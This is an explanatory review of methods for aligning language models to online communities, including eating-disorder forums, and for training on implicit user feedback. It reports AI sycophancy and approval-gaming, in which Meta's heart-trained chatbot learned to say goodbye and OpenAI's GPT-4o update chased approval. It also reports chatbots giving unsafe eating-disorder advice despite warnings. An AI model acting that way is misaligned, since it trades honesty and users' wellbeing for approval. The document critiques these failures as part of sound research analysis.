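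SHP also differs from a support forum. Its creators at Stanford chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where users value helpful answers and where comments have some objective basis rather than only personal experience. Members of a support forum talk mostly about personal experience. The creators also say the dataset isn't suitable for minimising harm, because they didn't design it to include toxic content.

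### Training on density instead of votes

A signal that picks the right reply 57–72% of the time contradicts the votes on 28–43% of pairs. The error rate in r/askculinary falls in the range where Gao and colleagues found that each additional wrong label harms DPO most. The HH-RLHF probes had similar error rates but needed 500 labels, whereas DGRO needed none.

Gerard and Volkova used Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, to test the effect on training. They used DPO to train one version on pairs ordered by votes and another on pairs ordered by density. They then counted how often each version assigned the higher average log-probability per token to the reply with more votes. Averaging over tokens keeps a reply from scoring lower merely because it is long.

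The density-trained model recovered "a substantial fraction" of the vote-trained model's accuracy in every subreddit. Gerard and Volkova report this fraction as a percentage, which again makes a weak signal look strong. If the vote-trained model is right 65% of the time, a coin toss achieves 77% of its accuracy. A model trained on randomly ordered pairs would be a more useful comparison, since it would show how much of the result comes from density and how much from what Pythia could already do.

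After density training, four other models with 2 to 8 billion parameters scored within 0.6 points of Pythia. The result therefore looks robust, but it also suggests that a larger model can't make up for errors in the signal.

Gerard and Volkova use these tests to justify applying DGRO to eating disorder and conflict-documentation communities, which have no labels. Whether the tests support this depends on what density measured in the seven subreddits.

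### Accepted, or merely typical?

The pool of reference replies contained both replies from each pair, with no record of which was more popular, so density measured only how closely a reply resembled other replies to similar posts. Its accuracy shows that the more typical of two replies tends to get more votes in these subreddits.

SHP includes a comment only if its score is at least 2, meaning that upvotes outnumbered downvotes. Even the losing comment in each pair had some approval, so it is reasonable to treat the whole pool as replies that the community accepted. But then the test compares accepted replies with slightly more popular ones. It can't support Gerard and Volkova's broader claim that rejected content lies in sparser regions, because the dataset contains almost no rejected content.

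One argument is that a typical reply is a good guide to preference because years of voting and moderation have shaped what members write. A newcomer who offers diet tips on a recovery forum gets no response and stops, while supportive replies accumulate. Typical replies might also do well for reasons unrelated to the particular community, such as answering the question, staying on topic and sounding familiar.

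People seem to like familiar text in general. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that found this tendency in human preference data and named it typicality bias. It also cites evidence that generated text gets worse at both ends of the likelihood range, so the most predictable text isn't the best. These findings concern how predictable a text is to a language model, not its density in embedding space. But they make it plausible that density could predict preferences better than chance without capturing any community's norms, and that training hard towards high density could eventually make replies worse.

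Gerard and Volkova grouped the test pairs by how lopsided the votes were and found that density was more accurate where agreement was stronger. The rank correlation was 0.48 across all the subreddits, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with agreement. They argue that accuracy wouldn't rise with agreement if density simply favoured certain replies regardless of context.

That argument doesn't hold, because a rule with a fixed bias can show the same pattern. Suppose a rule always picks the reply that shares more words with the post, and that this is the reply members truly prefer 70% of the time, whether or not the votes are close. Suppose the votes identify the truly preferred reply 60% of the time when scores are close and 90% when they are far apart. If the two kinds of error are independent, the rule matches the votes on 54% of the close pairs and 66% of the lopsided ones. It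 matches the votes more often on lopsided pairs only because those votes are more reliable.

The Stanford researchers observed the same thing with supervised models. They note that strongly held preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, so they recommend reporting accuracy at each level of agreement. They also warn that a more lopsided vote doesn't always mean stronger agreement. Scores are public and high scores attract more upvotes, so a comment with an early lead may pull further ahead because people copy earlier voters.

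The correlation also varied across the seven subreddits. It was significant in four and highest in r/asksciencefiction, at 0.90. Gerard and Volkova attribute the weaker results to small test sets, which is plausible for r/askhistorians and r/asksocialscience but not for r/changemyview, which had 1,836 test pairs. People post opinions there for others to challenge, and perhaps a persuasive reply is one the poster hasn't already heard many times.

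So the correlation shows that density is related to something voters care about, but not that this something is specific to the community. SHP already contains what's needed to test that more directly:

- **Split the pool.** Estimate density once from the preferred replies alone and once from the others. If approval shapes the dense regions, the preferred replies should give clearly better accuracy. If typicality explains the result, both halves should work about equally well.
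- **Swap the communities.** Judge pairs from r/askbaking by their closeness to replies from r/askculinary. A large drop in accuracy would point to local norms, as the wrong subreddit's name did for ComPO.
- **Try a simpler score.** Rank replies by their similarity to the post, or by length. If that does as well as density, there's little reason to mention norms.

For a support forum, the main concern would be replies that are common but unwelcome. Suppose "stay strong" and its variants make up 30% of the replies that members respond to warmly and 40% of those they ignore, while frank accounts of a setback make up 5% of the welcomed replies and 1% of the ignored ones. Ranking by density puts "stay strong" first because it is more common. Dividing each share of the welcomed replies by the matching share of the ignored ones gives 0.75 for "stay strong" and 5 for the frank accounts, so the frank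 accounts rank higher.

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) presents a training method based on the ratio between the densities of preferred and unpreferred outputs, which don't need to be paired. Applying it to a forum would require a record of what the forum rejected, but moderators usually delete the clearest examples. Ignored replies are a poor substitute because members may not have seen them.

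Density can also mislead when every reply in the pool is welcome. Suppose half of 150 accepted replies are frank and half are gentle, and the two groups form tight clusters a distance of 2 apart. Slightly more than half of all pairs then contain one reply from each group, so the median heuristic sets $\sigma$ to about 2. A candidate in the middle of either cluster has a density of 0.80, but one halfway between them has 0.88, so DGRO would train the model towards a compromise that no member has written.

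Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, warn that preference alignment in general carries this danger, since an average of conflicting preferences may match nobody's. In this example, a bandwidth of 0.5 would reverse the ranking, giving 0.50 to a reply that members do write and 0.14 to the compromise. Whether the model learns to hedge between frankness and gentleness would then depend on the bandwidth, a technical setting that no forum member chose.

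## Testing community alignment on eating disorder and conflict forums

Gerard and Volkova could check density against recorded votes on the seven subreddits. A forum without preference labels doesn't allow this check, so a developer has to build the test as well as the model.

The obvious way to test whether a model is aligned with a community is to survey its members. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) tried posting their test questions to the subreddits they were studying. Moderators removed the posts immediately, and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts, so the researchers had to rely on what members had already written.

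### A test made from old posts

He et al. collected posts from two groups of subreddits, five about politics and three about food and weight. The second group included r/EDAnonymous, where people with eating disorders share experiences and support. An algorithm sorted the posts by topic. For each topic, GPT-4o read batches of 50 posts from each subreddit in the group, then wrote three open-ended and two multiple-choice questions and answered them on behalf of each subreddit. The researchers instructed it to rely only on the posts and to ask questions that the subreddits would answer differently.

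The open questions from 85% of these rounds were used for training, and the multiple-choice questions from the other 15% were used for testing. In a harder version, the training and test questions shared no topics. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that GPT-4o had written for r/EDAnonymous. Random guessing among the four options would match that answer 25% of the time.

| Model and test | 300 forum posts in the prompt | Subreddit's name in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
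|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, familiar topics | 29.1% | 65.1% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new topics | 25.4% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5, familiar topics | 61.6% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5, new topics | 57.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Fine-tuning helped most on topics the model had already seen. On new topics, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 gained only 2 points over prompting it with the subreddit's name. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 102 questions, so that gain amounts to two questions.

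A bigger problem is that GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test answers, so a fine-tuned model could score well by learning GPT-4o's idea of the forum. He and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had three people who knew the diet communities search the subreddits and answer ten of the questions. For r/EDAnonymous, the human answers matched GPT-4o's on five. Random guessing would match at least five about 8% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the answer key represents the forum.

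One of the ten questions is about what to do after a relapse, and the options include trying again and seeking immediate professional help. Those two answers would distinguish between the two forums that agreed to "be supportive". But the test allows only one answer per subreddit, so it can't represent disagreement within a forum.

### Giving a model an eating disorder questionnaire

In a companion study, *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024), the same group used real tweets instead of machine-written answers as training data. They collected 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and body image, and grouped users by who retweeted whom. They identified six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders and another that opposes that community. Each training example paired a tweet with one of 20 general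 instructions, such as "What would you tweet?"

Each community had its own fine-tuned Llama 3 model, which wrote tweets on 27 topics. The evaluation compared these with real tweets for authenticity, emotional tone, toxicity and harm. The baseline was the same model with 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. An annotator familiar with eating disorder content on social media judged the fine-tuned model's tweet the better match in 248 of 300 comparisons.

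The researchers were testing how faithfully each model represented its community, so they wanted it to reproduce that community's level of harm. A model of the pro-eating-disorder community that wrote only careful, kind tweets would have failed the test.

Chu and colleagues then gave each model questions from the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, which identifies people at risk. They had each model answer every question 50 times and kept the most common answer. The screener's weight concerns score runs from 0 to 100.

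| Community | Weight concerns | Weight matters more than most things | At least moderately afraid of gaining 3 pounds | Reports behaviour such as purging or fasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro eating disorder | 45.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight loss drugs | 16.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Body image | 15.0 | No | No | No |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | Yes | No | No |
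| Anti eating disorder | 13.3 | No | No | No |

The order is plausible, but it doesn't diagnose the communities' members. A model has no body or eating habits, so its answers show only which option became most probable after training on those tweets. No members took the questionnaire, so the model's scores can't be compared with theirs. Some of the tweets may also not express anyone's beliefs about their own body. The published example from the keto community offers tips to "jumpstart" the reader's weight loss and looks like an advertisement.

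A developer could still use the questionnaire as a quick check for warning signs. If a model trained on a recovery forum scored close to 45, someone should review its replies before members see them. A low score would be less informative, because the questionnaire covers how the model describes itself and doesn't test what it would tell a person who is about to fast.

### Acceptance on Reddit, Twitter, forums and VK

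For their field tests, Gerard and Volkova applied DGRO to eating disorder communities on three kinds of platform and to conflict-documentation communities on VKontakte (VK), a Russian-language social network similar to Facebook. Clinicians and other medical professionals helped them select the eating disorder data.

| Community | Posts | Behaviour that counted as acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder support, Reddit | About 9.2 million | Upvotes, depth of the comments below |
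| Eating disorder support, specialised forums | About 1.6 million | Replies, continuation of the thread |
| Eating disorder support, Twitter | About 43,000 | Replies, retweets |
| Conflict documentation, VK | About 8.34 million | Likes, reposts |

These signals differ in meaning. An upvote or a like usually expresses approval, but a reply might be thanks, a correction, or alarm that someone has announced a fast. Arguments also produce deep comment threads. Gerard and Volkova don't say how many upvotes or replies a post needed, and they don't compare one signal with another. Their SHP test therefore supports using upvotes on Reddit better than it supports using replies on a forum.

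They trained Pythia, the 2.8-billion-parameter model from their earlier tests, on pairs that DGRO had ordered by acceptance density. They compared it with an unadapted model, a model with examples from the community in its prompt, and a model trained with SFT on the community's text. Three commercial language models (GPT-5-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each judged every comparison of replies three times, with the order randomised, which gave nine verdicts per comparison.

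The table shows how often the judges preferred DGRO's reply, with 95% confidence intervals. Ties are not reported separately.

| Community | Against the unadapted model | Against examples in the prompt | Against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder, Reddit | 75.4% ± 2.9 | 65.8% ± 3.1 | 53.8% ± 3.1 |
| Eating disorder, forums | 72.2% ± 3.2 | 64.1% ± 4.4 | 57.6% ± 3.3 |
| Eating disorder, Twitter | 76.1% ± 3.0 | 66.3% ± 4.1 | 56.9% ± 2.6 |
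| Conflict, VK | 80.7% ± 3.1 | 59.9% ± 3.2 | 55.3% ± 2.0 |

The large wins in the first column are over a weak baseline. Gerard and Volkova describe it as instruction-tuned, but they also say that all the models share Pythia's architecture, and Pythia's developers released it without instruction training. Pythia also learned mostly from English text, which may explain why the unadapted version did worst in Russian. The second column may partly reflect how badly a small model uses examples in its prompt. In a test by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1, which is nearly three times Pythia's size, did little better than chance with 300 posts in its prompt.

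The comparison with SFT matters most because both models learn from the community's text, but only DGRO adds the density signal. DGRO won in all four communities, but narrowly. It would have a 57.6% win rate if it were clearly better on about 15 prompts in 100 and won half of the rest. For a 53.8% win rate, it would have to be clearly better on about 8 in 100.

The Reddit figure is also uncertain because Gerard and Volkova report it as 53.8% in their table but 58.8% in their text, where they give a p-value below 0.001. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, 53.8% would have a p-value of about 0.02. The reported p-value therefore fits 58.8% better, and the misprint may be in the table, though the published numbers aren't enough to be sure. If the table is wrong, Reddit had the largest lead over SFT of the four communities instead of the smallest.

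### How far the judges can be trusted

To check the LLM judges, Gerard and Volkova had three domain experts per community assess 50 examples each, or 200 examples in total. They measured how well the experts agreed with one another using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement among the experts, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' alpha was 0.46, so they disagreed 54% as much as shuffled verdicts would. If each verdict was a choice between two equally popular options, two experts agreed about 73% of the time.

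The LLM judges' combined verdict matched the majority of the experts on 78.4% of examples. Gerard and Volkova conclude that the judges are at least as reliable as an additional expert, and the numbers support this fairly well. Under the earlier assumption that raters depart independently from a shared view, 73% agreement means that each expert matches that view about 84% of the time. A fourth expert would then match the majority of the other three about 79% of the time, almost the same as the LLM judges.

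Moderate agreement of this kind can support a claim about averages over many replies. It can't show that any particular reply is authentic, because the experts would often disagree about it. It also can't support a ranking of the four communities by how well the judges did. The judges' agreement with the experts ranged from 74.6% on the eating disorder forums to 82.0% on VK, but 50 examples per community are too few to distinguish those figures.

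A more serious limitation is that the experts compared a model's reply with a real reply from the community, not DGRO with SFT. Telling a small model's reply from a person's is probably easier than choosing between two versions of the same small model, so the judges may be less reliable when comparing DGRO with SFT, where the margin is narrowest. Gerard and Volkova write that experts preferred DGRO's responses to the baselines', but they report only how well the experts agreed, not which model the experts chose.

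This matters more if the judges' mistakes favour one model than if they are random. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If the judges match the shared view about 83% of the time, as the figures above imply, the 53.8–57.6% in the table would correspond to a true preference of about 56–62%. But if the two models were equally good, a bias towards DGRO that changed 4 to 8 verdicts in 100 would produce its whole lead over SFT. The judges disagreed with the expert majority on about 22 in 100.

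Fluency could bias the judging. In a published example, the SFT model's reply to someone about to binge says sorry twice, in slightly different words. DGRO's reply acknowledges the difficulty, mentions the person's progress and suggests a pause. It is clearly better, but a judge might prefer it for avoiding repetition, whether or not it sounds more like the forum. The evaluation again lacks a comparison with a model trained on randomly ordered pairs. Gerard and Volkova mention experiments that control for the amount of training, but don't report the results.

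### Authentic and harmful

The judges scored replies on relevance (how well they suited the post and the community's norms) and authenticity (how closely they matched the community's usual tone, framing and manner). Neither criterion covers a reply's possible effect on the reader.

Suppose the member who fears a relapse receives this reply: "Honestly, on days like that I just skip dinner and start fresh tomorrow." The reply is friendly, frank and relevant, and a real member could easily have written it, but it recommends skipping a meal to someone with an eating disorder. In a community that promotes eating disorders, the most authentic reply to a post about fasting might be advice on how to fast for longer.

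Conflict forums pose a similar problem, because a reply about a bombing could match a VK community's anger and vocabulary perfectly while blaming the wrong side. Gerard and Volkova warn that DGRO can reproduce harmful norms and misinformation, and say that any correction has to come from outside the density signal. Their evaluation doesn't measure how often DGRO reproduces either.

A capable, general-purpose model isn't necessarily safe either. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts, each combining a context with a request, either of which could be neutral or risky. "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" has a risky context and a neutral request, while a request for a 1,000-calorie meal plan is risky even without a diagnosis. They tested three open instruction-tuned models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

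One of the researchers, an eating disorder clinician, reviewed 268 of the replies and judged only 44.7% safe. About three quarters of the prompts for these replies contained a deliberate risk, so replies in everyday use might be safer. But even when both parts of the prompt were neutral, the clinician judged about 30% of the advice from Llama and Gemma unsafe, compared with 4% from Qwen. Some replies to riskier prompts opened with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist, then gave the advice anyway.

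Every complete refusal in the sample counted as safe, so a test of safety alone would give full marks to a model that refused to answer anyone who mentioned an eating disorder, including a member asking for help with a relapse. Pucci and colleagues report that the clinicians they consulted wanted replies to balance safety with empathy. A forum would therefore need separate scores for how well a reply suits its members and how likely it is to hurt them. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Generative AI for eating disorders*, comparing the language of AI replies with that of online peer support and analysing harms separately.

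### Clinicians, members and a stronger opponent

Adding "safety" to the LLM judges' instructions would be the easiest way to get the second score, but it may not work well enough. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed among themselves 75% and 72% of the time. With 25 questions in each field, each gap is about three questions. The explanations are more worrying than the percentages because GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice that the experts noticed, such as a reply that suggested a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Newer judges may do better, but that needs checking against clinicians.

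Clinicians could review DGRO by rating replies to the same posts from DGRO, SFT and real members, without being told which was which. They should rate each reply separately, because a reply can be preferred in a comparison even when both options are harmful. Including the real replies would show whether the model adds risk or repeats what the forum already contains. In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates and sorted the risks of generative AI for eating disorders into seven categories, which could be a starting point for the rating form.

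More than one clinician should rate each reply. Two annotators with eating disorder expertise labelled tweets for Chu and colleagues, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether a tweet was harmful was only 0.453. The sample also has to be large or use deliberately difficult prompts. If clinicians found nothing harmful in 200 ordinary replies, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 1.5%. Prompts like those of Pucci and colleagues would expose failures sooner, especially if they used the forum's own slang.

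Clinicians can't say whether members would welcome a reply, so members who agree to take part should judge whether they would want to receive it, not whether it sounds like the forum. They shouldn't also have to judge whether it is medically safe. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a 10-day study in which 26 patients used a chatbot built for eating disorders. Many of its responses were inappropriate or wrong, and none of the patients questioned them. People asked to look for mistakes might catch more than people who are just chatting, but a forum shouldn't rely on that.

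A member study would also require members to compare replies, which DGRO was designed to avoid. If members truly preferred DGRO to SFT 57.6% of the time, a study would need about 340 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At 53.8%, it would need about 1,360. Members would have to read up to 2,700 replies to confirm a difference that few of them would notice in use. A smaller study could still detect a large advantage, or show that members disliked both models.

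Such a study should compare DGRO with a current instruction-tuned model, since that is what members would probably use instead. The model's prompt should include the forum's rules and a few good exchanges. He et al. found that naming the subreddit closed most of the gap between GPT-3.5's score and its fine-tuned score, and current models follow instructions far better. A current model may also recognise a dangerous request that Pythia would answer in the style of the forum. DGRO might still match the forum's tone better, particularly in a community whose way of talking is hard to describe. But if clinicians and members were equally happy with the prompted model, an eating disorder forum would have little reason to train one on millions of its members' posts.

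## Learning from how users react in conversation

If a forum gives its members a chatbot, each conversation records how a member reacted to the chatbot's replies. The member may ask again, tap a heart, copy a sentence or leave. These reactions come from the person who needed the answer, whereas votes on a public thread come mostly from onlookers.

Users' reactions can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a member asks, "How do I get through dinner tonight?" and the chatbot offers five tips, such as eating with someone she trusts. She then writes, "But how do I get through it when the plate is in front of me?"

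She could send the same message for any of three reasons. She may be dissatisfied because the tips were too general, she may have liked them and want to know more, or dinner may have started and she may be frightened. A developer should make the tips less probable if she was dissatisfied and more probable if she was curious. If she is frightened, her message is weak evidence about the tips, and the next reply matters far more than any later training.

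### What follow-up messages taught two models

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopted a scheme that classifies rephrasing as negative feedback, assuming that the user wants a better response. They studied two collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models.

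In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, used to detect feedback automatically, found only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a model for complying with an inappropriate request. They therefore focused on complaints, and asked whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint than from the fact that a user complained.

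For each reply that received negative feedback, GPT-4o-mini wrote a replacement, either from the original question alone or from the question and the user's follow-up. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: question alone / with follow-up | WildBench: question alone / with follow-up |
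|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

Using the follow-up helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Most of the improvement over the original models came from copying a stronger model. Mistral started at −19 on WildBench, so even its worst result in the table is a large gain. Replacing randomly chosen replies also worked at least as well on WildBench as replacing replies that users had complained about.

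Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow instructions less closely. A separate check supports this. A reward model preferred the reply informed by the user's follow-up in 19% of LMSYS comparisons when it saw only the original question, and in 48% when it also saw the follow-up. The informed replies answered something the user hadn't yet asked. If the member at dinner wants help with the plate in front of her, a model trained this way may give that same help to people who only want to plan a meal.

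### Rereading a reply with hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the classifier and the replacement reply. They show the model the user's follow-up and measure how much this changes the probability of each token in the original reply. For token $y_i$, the signal is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

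where $x$ is the conversation up to the reply, $o$ is the follow-up and $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the reply. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive value and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The technique is a form of self-distillation, because the model that has seen the follow-up serves as teacher to the same model without it.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for only yes or no. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.5 before seeing the complaint and 0.05 after. The comma's value is then $\log(0.05/0.5)$, or about −2.3. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its value is about +0.12. The model therefore learns to stop after "YES" without learning to avoid that answer.

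Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project selected because they contained feedback. They also trained one model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. AlpacaEval measures a length-adjusted win rate (ties are not reported separately), IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last column covers difficult mathematics and coding.

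| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo3 7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

All but one of the improvements are modest. The gains don't come from imitating the logged replies, because ordinary SFT on those replies cut the smaller Qwen model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Results on hard prompts are mixed, so the doubt Liu and colleagues raised about complex requests remains.

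The method can also adapt a model to one person. After only 50 interactions, a simulated user who liked short, casual replies preferred the adapted model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons. However, the same language model played the user and judged the replies, and it gave feedback far more reliably than a frightened person would.

Self-distillation doesn't resolve the ambiguity of the second question about dinner, because the update depends on how the model interprets it. If the model mistakes distress for a complaint, the update will reflect that error. A clear message can also produce a bad update. If a member writes, "Stop telling me to see someone," the update makes the words that recommended treatment less probable. That may suit a member who has already tried treatment, but someone in danger might write the same sentence. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that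 the method can't distinguish harmless signals from harmful ones, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up.

### Mouse paths and webcams

Most people give no useful feedback in words, so *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people read. Its dataset contains 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks from 59 Mechanical Turk workers, who asked language models about topics from Wikipedia. With the workers' consent, a website recorded their mouse position and estimated their gaze through a webcam about ten times a second.

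In 695 of the tasks, workers compared two replies side by side. A reward model given only the text predicted their choice 55% of the time. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 64% using features such as how long workers spent on each reply and how far down they read.

That figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later used for testing. Accuracy was 61% with every feature included. Some features also cover the time when workers were recording their preferences, which ordinary users don't do.

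Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small models with a variant of DPO. The predictor without gaze data worked best, although its accuracy was slightly lower at 63%. Models trained on its labels won 53.5% of comparisons with their SFT versions and lost 42.0%. Models trained on labels from the predictor with gaze data won 50.1% and lost 45.9%, barely better than those trained with the text-only reward model (49.4% and 45.5%).

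The webcam added little to the predictions and seems to have made the trained models worse, so a forum for people with eating disorders would have no good reason to film its members' eyes. Mouse tracking is less intrusive, but it worked best on long replies, which people have to scroll through, and it can't be used for members on phones.

Reading time may also mean different things for different subjects. The workers tended to spend longer on replies they liked, but a member might linger over a calorie count because she can't stop checking it, and hurry past a kind reply because it makes her cry. A model trained on reading time would then learn to give her more calorie counts.

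### Silence as missing data

Clicks, copies and hearts are easier to interpret, but most replies receive none. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two statistical problems with treating a missing reaction as rejection. First, a user may like a reply without reacting to it. Second, some replies attract reactions more easily than others, so the replies with reactions aren't a random sample of the good ones. People copy a useful fact into a document, for example, but rarely a comforting sentence.

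Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each reply: $p$, that the user liked it, and $t$, that she would react to a reply like this if she liked it. A reaction occurs only if both conditions hold, so its probability is $pt$. After silence, the probability that she liked the reply is

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose the model initially thinks there is a 70% chance that she liked it. The table shows what silence implies in two situations.

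| Explanation for silence | Comforting reply ($t = 0.1$) | Useful fact ($t = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it but didn't react | 68% | 32% |
| Disliked it, and would have reacted to a good one | 3% | 55% |
| Disliked it, and wouldn't have reacted anyway | 29% | 14% |

Silence after the comforting reply barely changes the estimate, while silence after the useful fact lowers it from 70% to 32%. ImplicitRM trains the reward model on these estimates instead of marking every silent case as negative. It then uses the updated model to recalculate $p$ and $t$, and repeats the process.

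Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with known preferences by simulating which users would react. With silence treated as rejection, the reward model explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in true preferences on the three datasets. Their method raised these figures to 31%, 52% and 79%, while the best competing methods reached 28%, 48% and 75%.

Real reactions are harder to interpret. If 7% of replies of some kind receive a heart, 70% of users may have liked them and 10% of those reacted, or 10% may have liked them and 70% of those reacted. Both cases produce the same 7%, so a developer can't tell them apart from the reactions alone. ImplicitRM's equations treat $p$ and $t$ symmetrically, so exchanging the two estimates would fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but a developer would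 need some explicit labels to check whether they are.

The correction also doesn't account for who is reacting, because its only inputs are the prompt and the reply. If contented members often tap a heart and frightened ones never do, the reward model will mostly learn what contented members like.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta tested training on such reactions at scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, then compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter model in live use.

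| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Users often gave a heart to end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one example it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been, and in another it kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

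Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. For a member who has just mentioned a relapse, a warm farewell could be worse than a plain "What happened?" Hearts, the company's own measure, increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where this habit could do the most harm.

The replies became more cheerful, which isn't quite flattery. Training encourages flattery when people reward agreement. Suppose 6 in 1,000 users approve of a reply that endorses their plan and 3 in 1,000 approve of one that questions it. A reward model that scores replies by the log-odds of approval would score the first about 0.7 points higher. If that were the only reward and $\beta$ were 0.1, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective would multiply the odds of endorsing the plan rather than questioning it by about 1,000. Han and colleagues also found that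 the reward model tended to penalise justified refusals and was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so it would do little to prevent this kind of error.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had complained of sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

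OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account in May, *expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage highlighted by Willison (2025), OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal.

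According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but good results in trials with a small share of users convinced OpenAI to release it anyway. The trial data included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trials partly measured the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and said only that each may have contributed. Meta's experiment changed only the weight on hearts between versions, so it is better evidence that training on approval changes a model's behaviour. The GPT-4o case shows how easily such a change can reach the public. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI admitting that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice,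 which had not been a primary focus.

### Learning a rule from being ignored

Newcomers to a community often learn its rules by watching what gets a response. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents could do the same. A small newcomer model answered exam questions alongside two other models that shared a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others replied only "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning.

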